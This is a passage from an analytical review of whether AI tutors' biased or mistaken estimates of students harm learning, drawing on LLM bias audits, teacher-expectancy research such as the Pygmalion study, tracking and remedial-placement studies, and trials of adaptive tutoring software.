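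African American girls, by contrast, were rated 0.37 points above the unlabelled student on college advice when the models were given only the identity. When a description was vaguely negative, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student, as if applying a more lenient standard. ERROR requires the models to err on the low side. The evidence supports this fairly well for poorer students, at least where information is scarce, but not for race.

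*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) examined tutoring conversations, which neither audit did. Five language-model tutors taught mathematics, physics and chemistry to the same simulated student, also a language model. The researchers told the tutor one thing about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income, and kept the student's own instructions the same. Another model then judged, for each turn, whether the tutor found the mistake, broke the problem into steps, suggested something the student could do next, avoided giving away the answer, and corrected errors in a suitable tone. Its verdicts agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample of 180 turns.

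The researchers scored each gap between two groups from 0 to 1, where 0 means the differences between paired conversations balance out and 1 means they all favour the same group. They consider a gap of 0.10 large enough to matter in practice. In mathematics, the biggest gaps were in breaking problems into steps (up to 0.144) and suggesting a next action (up to 0.169). In physics, the gap in the tone of corrections ranged from 0.129 to 0.294, depending on the tutor. First language and immigration background had the largest effects, with a first-language gap in physics of 0.281 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.206 for GPT-5-mini. LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the weaker tutors, had the smallest gaps overall.

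That result changed when the tutors were given only a student's name. In physics, names that differed in both gender and ethnicity produced a gap of 0.205 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The average gap across tutors and types of name was about 0.14 in physics and about 0.07 in mathematics and chemistry. Leaving a student's background out of the profile may therefore not prevent these gaps if the name stays in.

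Zhao and colleagues also gave the tutor the wrong gender for a student who had stated the right one. In 11 of 15 comparisons the gap between male and female students grew, in one case from 0.073 to 0.238. A tutor could face the same conflict if its stored profile contradicted what the student had just written.

These numbers are averages of the gaps' sizes, regardless of direction, so they don't show whether immigrants, for example, received better or worse help. Random variation also pushes such averages above zero even when a tutor has no bias, so values near 0.07 may mean very little. The larger gaps are good evidence for TREATMENT, in the sense that the tutors changed how they taught when the description changed, but they provide almost no evidence about ERROR.

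### The first session and later ones

Adamczyk and colleagues varied how much information the models were given about each student, and found less bias when it was concrete. With vague descriptions, such as "hardworking" or "sometimes disengaged", the average difference between a labelled student and the unlabelled one was 0.19 points. With figures for grades and attendance, it was 0.07. For the income groups, the difference fell from 0.31 when the models were given only the identity to 0.08 when they were also given average grades and attendance. A grade average largely determines which of four options a counsellor would choose, so identity has little influence on the choice.

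The results also varied by model. GPT-5.2 showed a significant difference for only one of the 14 groups, but DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points above the unlabelled one when it had average figures. Concrete information is a good general remedy, but a school would have to check that it works with the model it has bought.

A tutor's first session resembles the worst condition in the counselling study, because the tutor may have an enrolment form that lists a first language or a disability but no answers from the student. The obvious precaution is to set some tasks before giving the model any of that background. If ten answers are nearly as informative as a hundred, the delay can be short, although Mohammadi and colleagues have not shown this for a student's first ten. But a student who reads English slowly may need plain wording from the first minute, and a tutor without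 that background will not provide it. The tutor could ask about wording separately and keep the answer out of its estimate of ability.

In later sessions the tutor has plenty of specific evidence, so a student's background should matter less, but whether it does depends on what the tutor stores. A note like "Solved seven of ten linear equations, with three sign errors" is concrete, while "Struggles with algebra" is closer to the vague descriptions that enlarged the bias. A tutor that periodically condenses its notes could turn the first kind of note into the second. None of these studies tested stored profiles of this kind, so this is an inference from the counselling results, but it is easy to act on.

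Specific evidence about a student can also be wrong. If a grader rejects two good explanations because of their phrasing, a student who earned eight out of ten is recorded as having six, and the score doesn't reveal the error. Detailed records protect students from assumptions about their background, but they don't correct a grader's repeated mistakes.

All the audits of student background used invented students or invented descriptions of students. The most realistic is a Stanford experiment covered by The Hechinger Report, in which researchers gave four models 600 real middle-school essays with different descriptions of the writer, including "unmotivated" and having a learning disability. All four models changed their feedback depending on the description, but the children never read the feedback. Zhao and colleagues used a simulated student partly because biased teaching could harm real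 ones. They acknowledge that simulated students differ from real ones in the errors they make, how long they persist and when they ask for help.

None of this work measures whether anyone learned less, and ratings of tutoring quality are a poor guide to learning. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a model judge rated tutoring as successful in 81.3 per cent of simulated conversations, but the simulated student could then solve a new problem in only about 42 per cent of them. A gap in how well a tutor seems to teach two groups therefore does not show how much real students' learning would differ.

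## What a teacher's false expectations do to achievement

The closest evidence on whether a wrong judgement changes what a student learns, as EFFECT requires, comes from human teachers. For almost sixty years, researchers have tried to measure the expectancy effect, the change in a student's achievement that a teacher's belief causes rather than correctly predicts. This is difficult because a teacher who expects little of a student is usually right, so a study has to create or find expectations that differ for reasons unrelated to the student.

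### The Pygmalion experiment

Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist, and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, created false expectations by deceiving teachers at an elementary school in South San Francisco where many of the families were poor (*Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged*, 1968). In May 1964 the teachers gave their pupils an ordinary intelligence test, believing it was a new Harvard test that predicted intellectual growth. In September the researchers gave the teachers the names of the children, about one in five, who would supposedly make unusual progress that year. The researchers had picked these "bloomers" from a table of random numbers, so any later difference between them and the other children had to come from the teachers' beliefs or from chance. To avoid doing harm, they named nobody as likely to do badly.

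By the end of the school year the named children had gained nearly 4 IQ points more than the others, and 7 points more on the reasoning part of the test. The advantage was largest in the first and second grades (ages six to eight). The researchers' book, *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, made the result famous.

The teachers also rated the children's behaviour and prospects. Many children whom the researchers had not named gained in IQ too, and the more they gained, the less favourably their teachers rated them. They gave the worst ratings to the children in the low-ability classes who had gained the most. If that finding is sound, a teacher may keep a low opinion of a child even after the child makes unexpected progress.

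Robert Thorndike, a testing specialist at Columbia University, objected that the test scores were impossible. According to the Shanker Institute's *False Research vs Public Schools* (1971), he pointed to one class with an average IQ of 31, far too low for children in an ordinary school. *Unfinished Pygmalion* (Snow, 1969) reported that the average reasoning IQ of all the first-graders before the experiment was 58, on a test with no norms below 60. One child scored 17 at the start and then 148, 110 and 112 on later tests. Jussim lists five bloomers with gains such as from 17 to 110 and from 113 to 211, and notes that the bloomers' advantage disappears without those five.

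The test's errors should affect both groups alike, but each class had only about five children named as bloomers, so a few wild scores could produce the whole difference by chance. The teachers also gave the tests themselves and may have coached or encouraged the children they had high hopes for. Snow adds that the teachers could not remember the names on their lists and reported having hardly glanced at them, which makes it harder to see how the lists could have changed their teaching for a year. The experiment was well designed, but its data are unreliable, so on its own it does not establish that teachers' false expectations raise children's test scores.

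### Planting a belief before and after teachers know the pupils

Other researchers repeated the experiment with mixed results. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combined 18 experiments and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. One SD is about 15 points on most IQ tests, so the average effect was between one and two points.

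The experiments behind that average had very different results. When teachers received the false information before meeting their pupils, the average effect was 0.32 SD, enough to put the average named child ahead of about 63 per cent of the others. After one week of contact it was 0.26 SD, after two weeks 0.08, and after more than two weeks slightly below zero. The length of prior contact accounted for more than half of the variation between experiments. Raudenbush's explanation is that teachers who already know their pupils do not believe the researchers. In one experiment that began late in the school year, 61 per cent of the teachers said afterwards that the test information had not led them to expect any improvement.

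The pattern by age fits this explanation. Among experiments with two weeks of contact or less, the effect was 0.31 SD in the first two grades, 0.04 in grades three to six, and 0.25 in grade seven. Seventh-graders had just moved to junior high school, where teachers had little contact with the students' previous teachers. In grades three to six, teachers may have known a child's reputation before the researchers told them what to expect.

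Raudenbush also checked whether coaching could explain the results. In the low-contact experiments whose testers did not know which children the researchers had named, the effect was still 0.21 SD. However, the one experiment that randomly varied what testers knew found an effect only when they knew the names, so some doubt remains.

The fall from 0.32 to zero shows that it is hard to give a teacher a false belief after two weeks of evidence, but not that a teacher who starts with a false belief loses it within two weeks. In the low-contact experiments, teachers received the false information first, and it still had an effect at the final test. Raudenbush suggests that early information shapes how teachers interpret what children do in the first days of school. An enrolment form that an AI tutor reads before the student's first answer resembles the researchers' list.

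### Effects in ordinary classrooms

Many later studies let teachers form their own expectations, since teachers do not normally base them on falsified tests. Researchers record the expectations early in the year and test the students at the end. They adjust for earlier achievement, family background and sometimes motivation, and treat the remaining link between expectation and result as self-fulfilling. In most of these studies, according to Jussim, an expectation one standard deviation (SD) higher goes with a result 0.1 to 0.2 SD higher. He estimates that self-fulfilling prophecies explain a quarter to a third of the link between expectations and achievement, and that the accuracy of teachers' expectations explains the rest.

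Even these figures may be too high. Jussim reviewed all the studies of this kind that he knew of and found an average effect of 0.17 SD, but only 0.07 SD when larger studies counted for more. An effect of 0.07 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, probably because small studies with weak results rarely get published. The adjustments are also incomplete. A teacher may notice in October that a child has started reading at home, which no earlier test score could show, and the analysis would then count an accurate forecast as a self-fulfilling one.

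In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, Hill and Jones (2021) separated the effect of teachers' expectations from their accuracy, using North Carolina school records from 2007 to 2013. Teachers rated every student's mastery of mathematics and reading on a four-level scale, just after the state tests but before seeing the scores. Some teachers give higher ratings than others to similar students, so Hill and Jones measured each teacher's general optimism from the ratings that teacher gave in other years. They then followed the same students from grade to grade and compared their scores under more and less optimistic teachers. A teacher's tendency to rate everyone high cannot reflect anything particular about one student, so if that student does better with optimistic teachers, the accuracy of their expectations cannot be the reason.

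Across about 2.5 million results, a teacher rating one level higher raised a student's score by 0.067 SD. The raw difference between students one level apart was 0.84 SD, so the expectation explains only about 8 per cent of that difference. The tests were multiple-choice and the teachers did not mark them, which rules out biased marking. Hill and Jones also checked whether next year's teacher appeared to affect this year's score, which would have exposed a flaw in the method. The effect they found was close to zero. They accept that no check can prove the method valid. For example, optimistic teachers might be more energetic, and that could raise scores too.

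Differences in optimism between teachers are also small. A teacher one SD more optimistic than average rates students only about a tenth of a level higher, which corresponds to less than 0.01 SD in test scores. An AI tutor's beliefs about students matter mainly if its errors are much larger than these differences or last much longer.

*Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2018) uses disagreements between teachers about the same student. In a national survey of American students who were in tenth grade in 2002, two of each student's teachers predicted how far the student would go in education. Suppose two students have similar backgrounds and grades, and the mathematics teacher expects both to finish college, but the English teacher expects it of only one. The mathematics teacher's equal forecasts suggest that the students are also alike in much of what teachers can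 see and researchers cannot. If the student whom both teachers expected to finish college is then more likely to do so, the English teacher's higher expectation may have helped.

Among about 6,000 students followed until 2012, a 10 per cent higher teacher expectation raised the chance of completing a four-year degree by about 1.2 per cent. That would lift the completion rate from 45 per cent to about 45.5 per cent. The estimate relies on disagreements between each student's English and mathematics teachers, but the English teacher may have seen a real talent that the mathematics teacher had no chance to see. Papageorge and colleagues argue that the disagreements are effectively random once they adjust for what is known about the student, and a second statistical model gave a similar result.

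They also found that teachers were generally too optimistic about students' college prospects, but that white teachers were less so about black students than about white ones. White teachers' forecasts for black students were therefore more accurate, but this put those students at a disadvantage because optimism helps. An auditor who checked only accuracy could approve a tutor that overestimates one group of students and assesses another accurately.

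### Low expectations, stigma and the passage of time

The argument about AI tutors concerns judgements that are too low, which have the least evidence. The best-known experiments only raised teachers' expectations. Jussim wrote in 2007 that high expectations help more than low ones harm, but elsewhere he calls the matter unclear because several studies suggest the opposite. Hill and Jones compare optimistic teachers with pessimistic ones, so their estimate covers low expectations too, but they assume that a rating one level too low reduces achievement by as much as a rating one level too high increases it.

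Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, concluded that effects are typically small but may be powerful among students from stigmatised groups. Some of the largest effects on record are for African-American students, poorer students and those with a history of low achievement. But in Hill and Jones's data, a rating one level higher raised scores by 0.059 SD for black students and 0.069 SD for white students (a difference that could easily be due to chance), and by almost the same amount for poor and better-off students. Their sample is far larger than the earlier ones, so the claim that stigmatised students are especially vulnerable now looks doubtful. However, they measured a teacher's general optimism, and a low opinion of one child may have a different effect.

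Researchers also dispute whether the effects build up over the years, which would make even a small yearly loss matter a great deal. In *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, Jussim reports that four studies had tested this directly in classrooms. None found accumulation, and all found at least some sign that the effects fade. One of the four, the Pygmalion experiment, had mixed results. The youngest bloomers lost much of their advantage in the second year, under new teachers, while those who had been in fifth grade showed their largest gains that year. Hill and Jones also found that a teacher's expectations had no effect on students' scores the following year.

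The college results seem to contradict this, because a teacher's belief in tenth grade still made a difference years later. Both findings could be true, because a student can catch up on test scores under the next teacher but may never revisit a decision at eighteen not to go to college. A temporary effect on learning or confidence can therefore have lasting consequences if it coincides with a choice that is hard to reverse.

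### How a belief reaches the student

Rosenthal later proposed four channels through which teachers act on their expectations: warmth, feedback, the difficulty of the work and the chances students have to respond. A meta-analysis by Harris and Rosenthal linked all four to both expectations and achievement, with the strongest links for warmth and the work itself. The student's self-image is a fifth channel. An AI tutor can reproduce some of these channels better than others.

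| Channel | What a teacher does for a student with good prospects | What an AI tutor can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Offers more encouragement, in words, voice, eye contact and posture | Wording, and tone of voice in spoken products |
| Feedback | Comments on the work more than on behaviour | The detail, focus and tone of each comment |
| Difficulty of work | Teaches more material, and harder material | The level of every task and explanation |
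| Chances to respond | Gives more opportunities to answer and succeed | How soon it offers a hint or gives the answer away |
| Self-image | Leads the student to expect more of themselves | Any level, score or label that the student can see |

A machine differs most from a teacher in warmth. Rosenthal and Jacobson suspected that tone of voice, facial expression, touch and posture accounted for much of the effect. They drew on an earlier experiment in which psychology students trained rats to run a maze. Students who believed their rats were bright handled them more, and more gently, and those rats learned better, although all the rats were of the same strain. A text-only tutor has none of these signals, but it can still be curt or encouraging, and language-model tutors have corrected students of different backgrounds differently.

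Feedback transfers more easily to AI tutoring because it is mostly words. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) studied 1,026 German first-graders in 64 classrooms and observed feedback in 19 of them. They looked at the part of each teacher's expectation that the child's attainment and abilities did not explain. Children whom teachers overrated received more feedback about their performance. The researchers could not confirm that feedback linked expectations to achievement, though it remains a plausible explanation.

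Teachers can also change their feedback when asked. *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations* (Evaristo, 2026) reports on a national study of nearly 1,000 American elementary and middle school teachers. A short prompt to give "wise feedback", which combines criticism with high expectations, made their comments more specific. It also revealed small differences by race and gender in what they wrote about students' mathematical ability and effort. A developer could give a language-model tutor a similar instruction, but should then check its feedback for the same differences. Because these results are about what teachers write, they support TREATMENT more than EFFECT.

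An AI tutor controls the difficulty of the work more completely than any teacher. A teacher with a low opinion of a student usually still gives her the same lesson as the rest of the class, whereas the tutor uses its estimate of her ability to choose every exercise. One of the 18 experiments Raudenbush reviewed tested something close to this. The researcher took two groups with similar scores and had one taught at a moderately higher level for a year. In one school, that group gained about 5 IQ points more than the other, but in another school there was no apparent effect.

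Chances to respond matter less in one-to-one tutoring, because Jane isn't competing with classmates for the next question. But a tutor that assumes she is stuck may give a hint before she has had time to think, or supply the answer.

An AI tutor's estimate of a student can affect the student's self-image without any human involvement if the student can see it. In the college study, students with more hopeful teachers in tenth grade had higher expectations of themselves two years later, spent more time on homework and earned better grades. Papageorge and colleagues cannot tell which of these changes came first. Bauer and Gill's experiment with erroneous scores suggests that a displayed level might have a similar influence, although a child may care much less about a program's estimate than a teacher's opinion. Hiding the level would not remove the effect entirely, since students may also judge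 themselves by how easy their work is.

### Whether a tutor would do less harm or more

The teacher research supports two opposite predictions about AI tutors. The hopeful one is that a tutor should do less harm than a teacher with the same false belief. A tutor lacks most of the demeanour that may convey a low opinion. It also revises its estimate after every answer, whereas Jussim reports that self-fulfilling prophecies are stronger among rigid teachers, who are slow to change their minds. If teachers' expectations, working through all five channels, have an average effect of only about 0.07 SD, a tutor with fewer channels might have a smaller one.

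On the pessimistic view, the effects of human teachers' false expectations are small partly because students keep changing teachers. In North Carolina, the optimism of a student's teacher one year was almost unrelated to that of the next year's teacher, and 69 per cent of students had both a teacher of above-average optimism and one of below-average optimism. If the errors of five successive teachers are independent, their average is typically less than half the size of one teacher's error. A student who uses the same AI tutor for five years gets no such averaging if the tutor keeps the same bias.

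The evidence that effects fade also comes largely from children who changed teachers. Hill and Jones separately analyzed the few students who kept the same teacher for a second year. Among these students, each one-level rise in the teacher's expectation at the end of the first year raised second-year scores by about 0.18 SD, nearly three times the main estimate. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.38, but of all the situations in these studies, keeping the same teacher is the most similar to having a tutor that keeps its record of a student.

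A pessimistic teacher affects a few dozen students a year, while the same fault in a popular AI tutor could affect hundreds of thousands. An effect of 0.07 SD would be no larger for each student, but it would push all of them in the same direction. However, a fault that affects so many students is also easier to detect in the data than one teacher's private opinion, and the company can correct it for everyone with one update.

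Which prediction is right probably depends on where the error comes from. If a tutor starts with too low an estimate but marks answers correctly, constant updating gives it an advantage over a stubborn teacher. If its grader regularly marks a student's correct answers wrong, each update repeats the error, and the student doesn't get the fresh start that a new teacher would have offered in September.

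## What being given easier or harder work does to learning

Most studies of teacher expectations measure the combined effect of task difficulty, tone, feedback and the other ways teachers act on their expectations. An AI tutor acts on a low estimate of a learner mainly by setting easier tasks, so the estimate's effect on learning depends largely on what easier work does on its own.

Schools and software adjust the difficulty of students' work in different ways. Tracking places students in separate classes, courses or schools based on their judged ability. A teacher can also group students within one class and give each group different work. Adaptive software chooses the difficulty of each task separately.

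| Practice | What one decision controls | Who can see it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A year or more of lessons, with the teacher and classmates | The whole school | A new test, a timetable change or a transfer |
| Grouping within a class | Part of the work in one subject | The class | The teacher moves the student, sometimes the same day |
| Task-by-task adaptation | One exercise | Often nobody, including the student | The next answer |

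An AI tutor that adapts task by task may also use a placement test, which works more like tracking.

### Tracking and the gap between students

*The Effect of School Tracking on Student Achievement and Inequality* (Terrin and Triventi, 2022) combined results from 53 publications that compared secondary school systems with more and less tracking. Tracking had no clear effect on average achievement (−0.063 SD, which could easily be chance), but it raised inequality by 0.117 SD. Inequality here covers both the spread of students' scores and the influence of family background on them.

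Terrin and Triventi point out that an average near zero may hide gains in the higher tracks and losses in the lower ones. Many of the studies also rely on tests taken at 15, when some countries have only just begun tracking. *Early tracking and different types of inequalities in achievement*, which pools 21 rounds of international tests, also found wider gaps between social groups in countries that track early, and no evidence of better performance. Its estimates varied a good deal between sets of tests because there are few countries to compare.

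These studies are a poor guide to what an AI tutor's easier tasks would do. They compare whole systems, and Terrin and Triventi excluded research on how being in a given track affects an individual student. Higher tracks may also have more able classmates, more motivated teachers and more money, none of which a tutor changes when it sets an easier exercise. Unequal resources probably explain part of the harm. *Four decades of research on the effects of detracking reform* found that low achievers gained 0.11 or 0.28 SD, depending on the averaging method, when schools abolished tracks, while other students were unaffected. It recommends such reforms especially where lower tracks have had fewer resources.

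A recent English study found no such harm to low attainers. Most English secondary schools teach mathematics in "sets", separate classes for students with similar results in that subject. *The Student Grouping Study* (Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 69 schools that did this with 28 similar schools that taught mixed classes, following students from age 11 to 13. Low attainers learned about the same amount in both. In an older summary of 58 studies, cited in the Research Schools Network's *To set or not to set that is the question*, low attainers were three months behind under setting and streaming.

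The high attainers are more relevant to EFFECT. In mixed classes, they finished 0.14 SD, or about two months' progress, behind similar students in sets. The researchers observed lessons in some of the schools and found that mixed classes moved at closer to the pace of a bottom set. Able students got extension tasks, but these often had little to do with the lesson, and the class rarely discussed them. Students who could have managed harder work therefore got slower lessons, much as an underestimated student would, and they learned less.

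The evidence for that explanation is only moderate. The schools had chosen how to group their students, so they may have differed in other ways. About 29 per cent of students were also missing from the final analysis. A critical reply from the publisher Lawrence Wishart argues that regrouping students hardly changed how teachers taught mathematics. If so, that would also explain why low attainers did equally well in both kinds of school.

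### The Kenyan experiment

*Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2010) presents the strongest challenge to a simple case against sorting children by achievement. The experiment covered 121 Kenyan primary schools, each with two first-grade classes. In 61 schools, children were assigned to classes at random. In the other 60, children with higher initial achievement went into one class and those with lower achievement into the other.

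After 18 months, children in the schools with sorted classes scored 0.14 SD higher on average than children in the schools with randomly assigned classes. Children in both the upper and lower halves gained, and the advantage was still there a year after the programme ended.

Comparing the children near the cut-off comes close to the counterfactual test for a self-fulfilling judgement. Children just below the middle of the initial ranking went into the lower class, and nearly identical children just above it went into the upper one. If a lower placement by itself held children back, those just below the middle should have finished behind, but on average the two groups did equally well.

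Duflo and colleagues explain this with a model in which pupils learn less the further the teaching is from their own level, and nothing if the distance is too great. Stronger classmates also help directly. A child at the top of the lower class loses those classmates but gets lessons closer to their level than the upper class would offer, particularly if the upper class's teacher aims at the best pupils. These two effects seem to have cancelled out. Sorting helped the weaker children because their teacher could teach material they could follow.

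However, a wrong placement in this experiment was a small error, because both classes were in first grade and a child in the lower one was not a year behind in the curriculum. The cut-off comparison also covers only children in the middle of the range. A child who belonged near the top but had a bad day on the first test would have been much further from the level of the lower class, and the same model predicts a loss for that child. An AI tutor can make much larger mistakes, because it can set work several grades below a student's own.

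### Students placed too low by mistake

Most research on sorting is about whether students do better in groups that suit them, but American community colleges offer evidence on students placed in the wrong group. Many have long given new students a short test in mathematics and English and sent those with low scores to remedial courses, which take time and money but usually earn no credit towards a degree.

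*Improving the Targeting of Treatment* (Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield, 2014) used college records to predict how each student would have done in the college-level course. It counted a placement as severely wrong if a student predicted to earn at least a B went into remediation, or a student predicted to fail went into the college-level course. By this standard, the tests misplaced about one student in four in mathematics and one in three in English. Placing a capable student too low (under-placement) was the more common mistake.

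That is the consistent downward error that ERROR requires, although here it came from a test and a cut-off score, not an AI tutor. The figures are based on predictions, since nobody can observe how a student in remediation would have done in a course they didn't take. The study also found that using high-school grades, with the test or instead of it, would prevent many of the errors. Grades reflect years of work rather than one day's performance on a short test.

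Barnett, Kopko and colleagues (2020) tested this remedy in *Who Should Take College-Level Courses?*, a randomised trial with nearly 13,000 students at seven community colleges in New York State. The colleges placed half the students by the usual test and half by a formula that combined the test with high-school grades and other information. Because the researchers could work out both placements for every student, they could compare the students whom the formula moved up with those it would have moved up had they not been randomly assigned to the usual test.

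Students who moved up into a college-level course were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to complete one in that subject within three terms. Students whom the formula moved down were less likely to do so, by a similar margin.

The second result suggests that accurate placement is not enough. The formula used more information than the test and assigned these students to remediation, yet moving them down still reduced their chance of finishing the course. This is partly because students who begin with a remedial course have fewer terms left for the main one. Course completion also measures progress through college, which isn't quite the same as knowledge of mathematics. That distinction may matter little to students, since starting lower can mean they never reach the material in the main course, even if the remedial lessons were well taught.

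### Going back or going on

Schools face the same choice when a class has missed material. They can teach the earlier grade's lessons first, or start the current grade's work and fill each gap as it comes up. *Accelerate, Don't Remediate* (2021), a report by the non-profits TNTP and Zearn, compared these approaches after the school closures of 2020. It used records from Zearn's mathematics platform for classes whose students had started at the same level. Students in classes that started the current grade's work completed 27 per cent more grade-level lessons than students in classes that went back, and struggled less with them.

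The comparison is weaker than its title suggests. A class that spends weeks on last year's lessons will almost inevitably complete fewer of this year's. Teachers also chose the approach, and they may have gone back with the classes they knew were struggling most. Zearn had an interest in the result because it designs and promotes its lessons for the approach that came out ahead. The outcome was progress on Zearn's own platform, with no independent test. The report is more persuasive on who had to go back. Students of colour and students from poorer families were more likely to get earlier-grade work even when they had already succeeded with grade-level lessons.

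A randomised experiment gives better evidence on the related practice of keeping students on an exercise until they show mastery. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee during one class period. Some students could move on freely after a few questions. Others first had to get three answers in a row right, which is a simpler form of the mastery threshold in the Cognitive Tutors.

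Among students without AI help, the rule added 4.6 questions and almost seven minutes to the first exercise. It raised the share who reached three in a row by 29 percentage points. A week later these students did no better on questions of the same kind.

Only 1.2 of the 4.6 extra answers were right. Some students may have reached the threshold by persistence or lucky guesses, in which case the platform recorded mastery that soon disappeared. The rule didn't measurably harm anyone either, but it was tested over only one lesson. Over a term, students held on early exercises would probably reach fewer of the later ones. Among students under the rule, those who had an AI tutor to guide them through their mistakes scored about 3 percentage points higher on the delayed question for the first exercise, though the difference may be due to chance. More questions at the same level seem to help little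 unless the student also works on them differently.

### When software chooses the level

The best-known success for adaptation is Mindspark, an Indian program that tests students when they first log in and then sets work at the level it finds, often several grades below their class. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports a trial that used a lottery to award free places at after-school Mindspark centres in Delhi. After about four and a half months, the winners were ahead of the losers by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi, which are large effects for so short a time. But the winners also got extra hours of study and small-group teaching, so the trial cannot show how much the choice of level contributed.

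Of these studies, *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning* (de Barros and Ganimian, 2021) comes closest to varying only the level of the work. The 1,528 students, in grades six to eight at 15 selective public schools in Rajasthan, all used Mindspark. Half got mathematics exercises at the level the program had diagnosed, while the other half got only exercises for their own grade, with some adjustment of difficulty within it. Neither the students nor their teachers knew who was in which group.

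The diagnosis put the average sixth-grader two grade levels behind, so for most students, work at the diagnosed level meant easier work. After nine months, the students who got it were ahead by an average of only 0.05 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weakest quarter gained 0.22 SD, which implies an effect of about zero for the other three quarters. Many of those students must also have been working below their grade, and months of easier exercises neither helped nor visibly harmed them.

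That is evidence against a strong form of EFFECT, in which making work easier always lowers achievement, but the evidence is limited. The final test's topics followed an international framework for fourth-graders, so the test was probably better at detecting progress in the basics than lost ground in eighth-grade algebra. Students used the program in the school's computer lab in addition to their usual mathematics lessons, so they still did grade-level work in those lessons. Most of them really were behind, so the trial shows how easier work affects students who need it but provides little evidence about students whom a program has underestimated.

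J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* describes a later, larger trial of Mindspark in 80 government schools in Rajasthan, in which the program's makers took part. Commenting on a paper about this move from after-school use into the school day, the education writer Stephen Downes notes that students at all levels gained similar amounts. For weaker students, the gain was larger in proportion to what they would otherwise have learned. This fits the Kenyan explanation, since a student who can't follow the ordinary lesson misses little learning by leaving it for an hour.

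Newer trials have had mixed results on whether adaptation helps. The largest, *Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 315 primary-school classes in rural China, with 8,647 students, to AI-personalised software, ordinary software or other educational activities. Personalisation did not significantly improve achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out any benefit large enough to matter. This was true for weak and strong students and for easy and hard test questions. For students in the middle third, personalisation may have been worse than the ordinary software.

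The results appeared in 2026, but the software predates language-model tutors. Students used it for about ten weeks between April and June 2021, according to the trial's registration, Loyalka's *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (2021). Software of any kind may also add little in these schools. *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech* (Ma, Fairlie and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in rural China in which practice on a computer taught students little or nothing more than the same sort of practice with pencil and paper.

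The Chinese result could mean that the level of practice tasks matters less than makers of adaptive software suppose. It could also mean that gains for students given tasks at the right level balanced losses for students the software had misjudged. The poorer result in the middle third fits the second reading, but it fits chance equally well. Software can also work without adapting. Many teachers who use the American program ASSISTments assign everyone the same textbook questions, and FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that a large randomised trial in Maine confirmed the program's early promise.

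Adapting the difficulty of problems worked better in a trial with a language-model tutor. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a five-month Python course taught at ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. Half did practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those in the algorithm group scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without AI help. The advantage was 0.215 SD for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some programming.

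The algorithm's estimates drew on more than right and wrong answers. Beginners in programming rarely get a problem right on the first attempt, often because of a typo, and Chung and colleagues note that Bayesian knowledge tracing would have rated these students as never mastering anything. Their system instead used a language model to assess how many serious attempts a student needed and how productively the student talked to the chatbot.

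Students in the adaptive group got harder problems on average than those with the fixed order, completed about the same number, and spent more time and more attempts on them, so their gains did not come from easier work. In each module, everyone had to do at least two "very hard", two "hard" and two "medium" problems out of about 15, so the algorithm could not confine a student to easy work, however low its estimate of them fell. The result is therefore good evidence for adaptation with a guaranteed share of demanding problems. A tutor with no such minimum might do worse, especially for the students it underestimates.

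### When easier work helps and when it harms

Easier work helps when a student is so far behind that the ordinary lesson teaches them almost nothing. This was true of the weakest quarter of the Rajasthan students and of many children in Kenya's mixed classes. The evidence suggests that easier work neither helps nor harms a student much if they are only slightly behind.

Even a student with a real gap has to return to the main course eventually, and work at the right level may not be enough to get her there. Suppose a sixth-grader is two grade levels behind and the tutor sets fourth-grade work. If she covers one grade level a year, she will still be two levels behind when she finishes school, even if every task is at the right level. If she covers one and a half levels a year, she will catch up in four years. To return sooner, she needs a faster pace, more time, or easier tasks limited to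 the gaps that block the current lesson. The average student in Rajasthan was two levels behind in sixth grade and two and a half in eighth, so ordinary schooling was not closing the gap.

Easier work does most harm to students who were ready for something harder, because they have no gap to fill and the time is lost. How much they lose depends on how far below their level the work is, how long it lasts and whether it replaces the main course or is added to it. Slower classes set the able English students back by about two months over two years, and easier work made college students less likely to complete the course.

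EFFECT therefore holds for some students and not for others. It is most plausible where a tutor chooses a student's course or unit, keeps that choice for months and is the student's main source of new material. The least plausible case is a tutor that supplies an hour's practice a week alongside a class that everyone attends, because the class still covers the harder work whatever the tutor's estimate of the student.

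## Why a tutor may fail to notice a wrong estimate

Work that is too easy harms a student more the longer it continues, and how long it continues depends first on whether the student's answers reveal that the tutor's estimate is too low. Normally they should, because a student whose ability is above the estimate gets more tasks right than the tutor predicted, and each extra success raises the estimate. The fourth premise, NO SELF-CORRECTION, is that this correction does not happen for some students.

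### One wrong mark and many

Suppose a tutor aims for 75 per cent success and has estimated Jane's ability correctly. She gives a correct explanation in unusual words, and the grader marks it wrong. The estimate falls by 0.15 instead of rising by 0.05, which leaves it 0.2 lower than it would have been. The tutor then sets slightly easier tasks, so Jane gets about 79 per cent right instead of 75, and the extra successes raise the estimate again. After about 20 answers, half the error has gone.

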